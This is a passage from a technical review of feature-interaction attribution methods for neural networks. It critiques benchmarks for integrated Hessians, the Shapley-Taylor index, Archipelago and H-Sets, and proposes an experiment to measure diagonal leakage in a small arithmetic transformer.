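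Baniecki and colleagues measured how many of the marked pairs appeared among the strongest interactions, up to the top 15%. This limit is generous, since a prompt of 30 tokens has 870 directed pairs and about 130 of them qualify. Meta-AttnLRP found marked pairs at a higher rate than ordinary AttnLRP, and model size made no significant difference.

The comparison favours the metagame because AttnLRP has no score for pairs. Baniecki and colleagues constructed one by taking the absolute value of the sum of the two tokens' scores. Two tokens with scores of 3 and −3 therefore receive a pair score of 0, whereas adding the absolute values of their scores would have given 6. They chose this rule to show cases that first-order scores miss.

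The marked pairs also record what a person expects to interact, which may differ from what the model uses. Baniecki and colleagues call the study a "qualitative showcase of a few prompts" and say that a rigorous comparison would need to test faithfulness to the model. The study does not score the individual effects or include a serial method.

### Models trained on known rules

A better test of faithfulness uses a task whose rules are known and a model that has learned them. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* runs this test on small recurrent networks that classify strings of symbols with 100% accuracy. In the first task, a string is valid if its first two symbols are equal, whatever follows. In the second, strings of round and square brackets must be correctly nested, so each opening bracket interacts with its matching closing bracket. A third test uses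 RoBERTa, a language model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and checks whether each word interacts with the word it depends on grammatically.

The score is the average rank of the correct pair, where 1 means that it always comes first and about 0.5 is chance. Integrated Hessians leak and the Shapley-Taylor index does not, so the two are worth comparing:

| Task and baseline | Integrated Hessians | Shapley-Taylor index |
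|---|---|---|
| Equal symbols, zeros | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Equal symbols, random valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal symbols, random invalid strings | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Brackets, zeros | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Brackets, other type of bracket | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| English sentences, zeros | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The paper concludes that integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions. That is fair for the bracket task, where no baseline brings their score above 0.84, but too strong for the first task, where they retrieve them perfectly with valid strings as baselines.

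The choice of baseline matters more for finding the right pair than the choice between the two methods. Changing the baseline raises the result for integrated Hessians from 0.31 to 1.00 on the same network. With zeros as the baseline, the two methods perform almost equally on both artificial tasks. Only one of them leaks, so leakage does not explain this pattern well.

The ranking also does not test the size of each interaction or the values on the diagonal, although both are known for the first task. Suppose there are three equally common symbols, masking replaces a symbol with a random one, and the network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. The average output is 1/3 whether both of the first two symbols are masked or only one is. Neither symbol has an individual effect, so their diagonal entries should be 0, and for a valid string, the interaction is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/3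 = 2/3. The serial Shapley value would put 1/6 on the diagonal for each symbol, an error that this benchmark could have detected.

### Older and newer benchmarks for interactions

*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) introduced Archipelago, an earlier method that searches for interactions and scores them in separate steps. Like integrated Hessians, Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on the paper's test function made of products. It also ranked them perfectly on the three functions with logical conditions, which involve up to 20 features at once. On those three, the competing methods that had results scored between 0.50 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance.

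The functions were chosen to suit Archipelago. It examines each pair in only two settings, with all other features present and with all of them masked, and most of these conditions apply in those settings. A random mixture of present and masked features almost never satisfies a condition on 20 features. All four functions also contain an individual term for every feature, but the test evaluates only pairs.

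For trained models, the paper compares attributions with human judgments. Archipelago scores a feature group I by its total effect, f(I) − f(∅). In the running example, the pair would get 20, which includes the individual effect of x1. The paper defends this choice with the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index give positive scores to pairs of these adjectives, which the paper considers uninterpretable because the words are negative.

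The positive scores make sense as interactions, however, because once a review has called a film "bad", adding "awful" lowers its rating by less than "awful" would on its own. Methods that report only the interaction are therefore at a disadvantage in a test that compares the scores of phrases with human ratings of their sentiment. In this test on the language model BERT, the correlation was 0.13 for integrated Hessians, 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 0.84 for Archipelago. The difference reflects what each method is designed to measure as much as how well it measures it.

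The paper's test on single words comes closest to measuring individual effects, because Archipelago's score for a single word is that word's pure individual effect. These scores correlated at 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for ordinary integrated gradients. Both figures cover only the highest and lowest tenths of each method's scores. The paper lists no result for integrated Hessians, so this test provides no evidence about their diagonal either.

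*H-Sets* uses indirect measures to evaluate interactions in image classifiers, citing the lack of known answers as a reason. One measure gives better scores to explanations that concentrate on few pixels. The other removes the most important pixels and records how far the model's performance falls. The H-Sets method had the best removal scores in the main comparison. On the VGG network with ImageNet pictures, for example, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.27 for Archipelago and 0.13 for integrated gradients.

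But in another test in the same paper, DeepLIFT, which does not score interactions, gets 0.43 on that network. A method can thus get a high removal score without any information about interactions. The researchers also planted a patch in pictures of handwritten digits so that a classifier would rely on it, and H-Sets located the patch. The correct region is known in this test, but the paper reports only example images, and the patch could influence the classifier without interacting with anything. H-Sets does not measure individual effects or single pairs, and the paper does not compare it with integrated Hessians.

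| Experiment | What it scores | Scores individual effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Pairs of words and image patches | No |
| Concept maps | Location of concepts | No |
| Gemma 3 prompts | Rank of marked token pairs | No |
| Known rules | Rank of the correct pair | No |
| Archipelago, artificial functions | Rank of interacting pairs | No |
| Archipelago, language model | Words and phrases against human ratings | Yes, for single words |
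| H-Sets | Concentration and pixel removal | No |

### An experiment that would isolate leakage

A direct test would change only whether the target feature stays present, holding the model, baseline, inputs and inner method fixed. It would compare the serial Shapley value with the Meta-Shapley value, and integrated Hessians with Meta-IG. The error for each feature is the difference between its diagonal entry and f({i}) − f(∅). Both f({i}) and f(∅) should come from the trained model, because using the rule it was meant to learn would mix leakage with training errors.

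The arithmetic transformer is well suited to this. It has 19 · 2 · 19 = 722 possible inputs without masks. Adding the mask as an option in each position gives 20 · 3 · 20 = 1,200, so 1,200 runs would provide every output that both Shapley tables need for all 722 problems. For a model that averages perfectly, the diagonals should be as follows, where a and b are the two numbers:

| | First number | Sign | Second number |
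|---|---|---|---|
| Pure individual effect | a | 0 | 0 |
| Serial Shapley value, a + b | a | b/4 | b/4 |
| Serial Shapley value, a − b | a | −b/4 | −b/4 |
| Meta-Shapley value | a | 0 | 0 |

The serial error for the sign should have an average size of about 1.2 over all problems. The first number is a control because it is not part of any interaction, so both methods should give it the same score. If its scores differ, the network has learned something other than perfect averaging.

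No such prediction is possible for Integrated Hessians, because their error depends on how the network behaves between the mask and the real tokens. An experiment would first have to check the sum of the table to rule out numerical errors. It could then locate the source of the error using Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's augmented version, which assigns the pure effects of single features and pairs directly. The difference between the ordinary and augmented diagonals is the leakage from pairs. Any remaining error in the augmented diagonal comes from interactions among three or more features.

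The Meta-Shapley value and Meta-IG are proven to give the correct diagonal, so the experiment would measure how large the serial error is in trained networks, and how often it changes the sign of an individual effect or ranks the wrong feature first. For AttnLRP and other methods the proof doesn't cover, the experiment would also test the metagame, by checking whether the score a token gets on its own matches the change in output it causes on its own.
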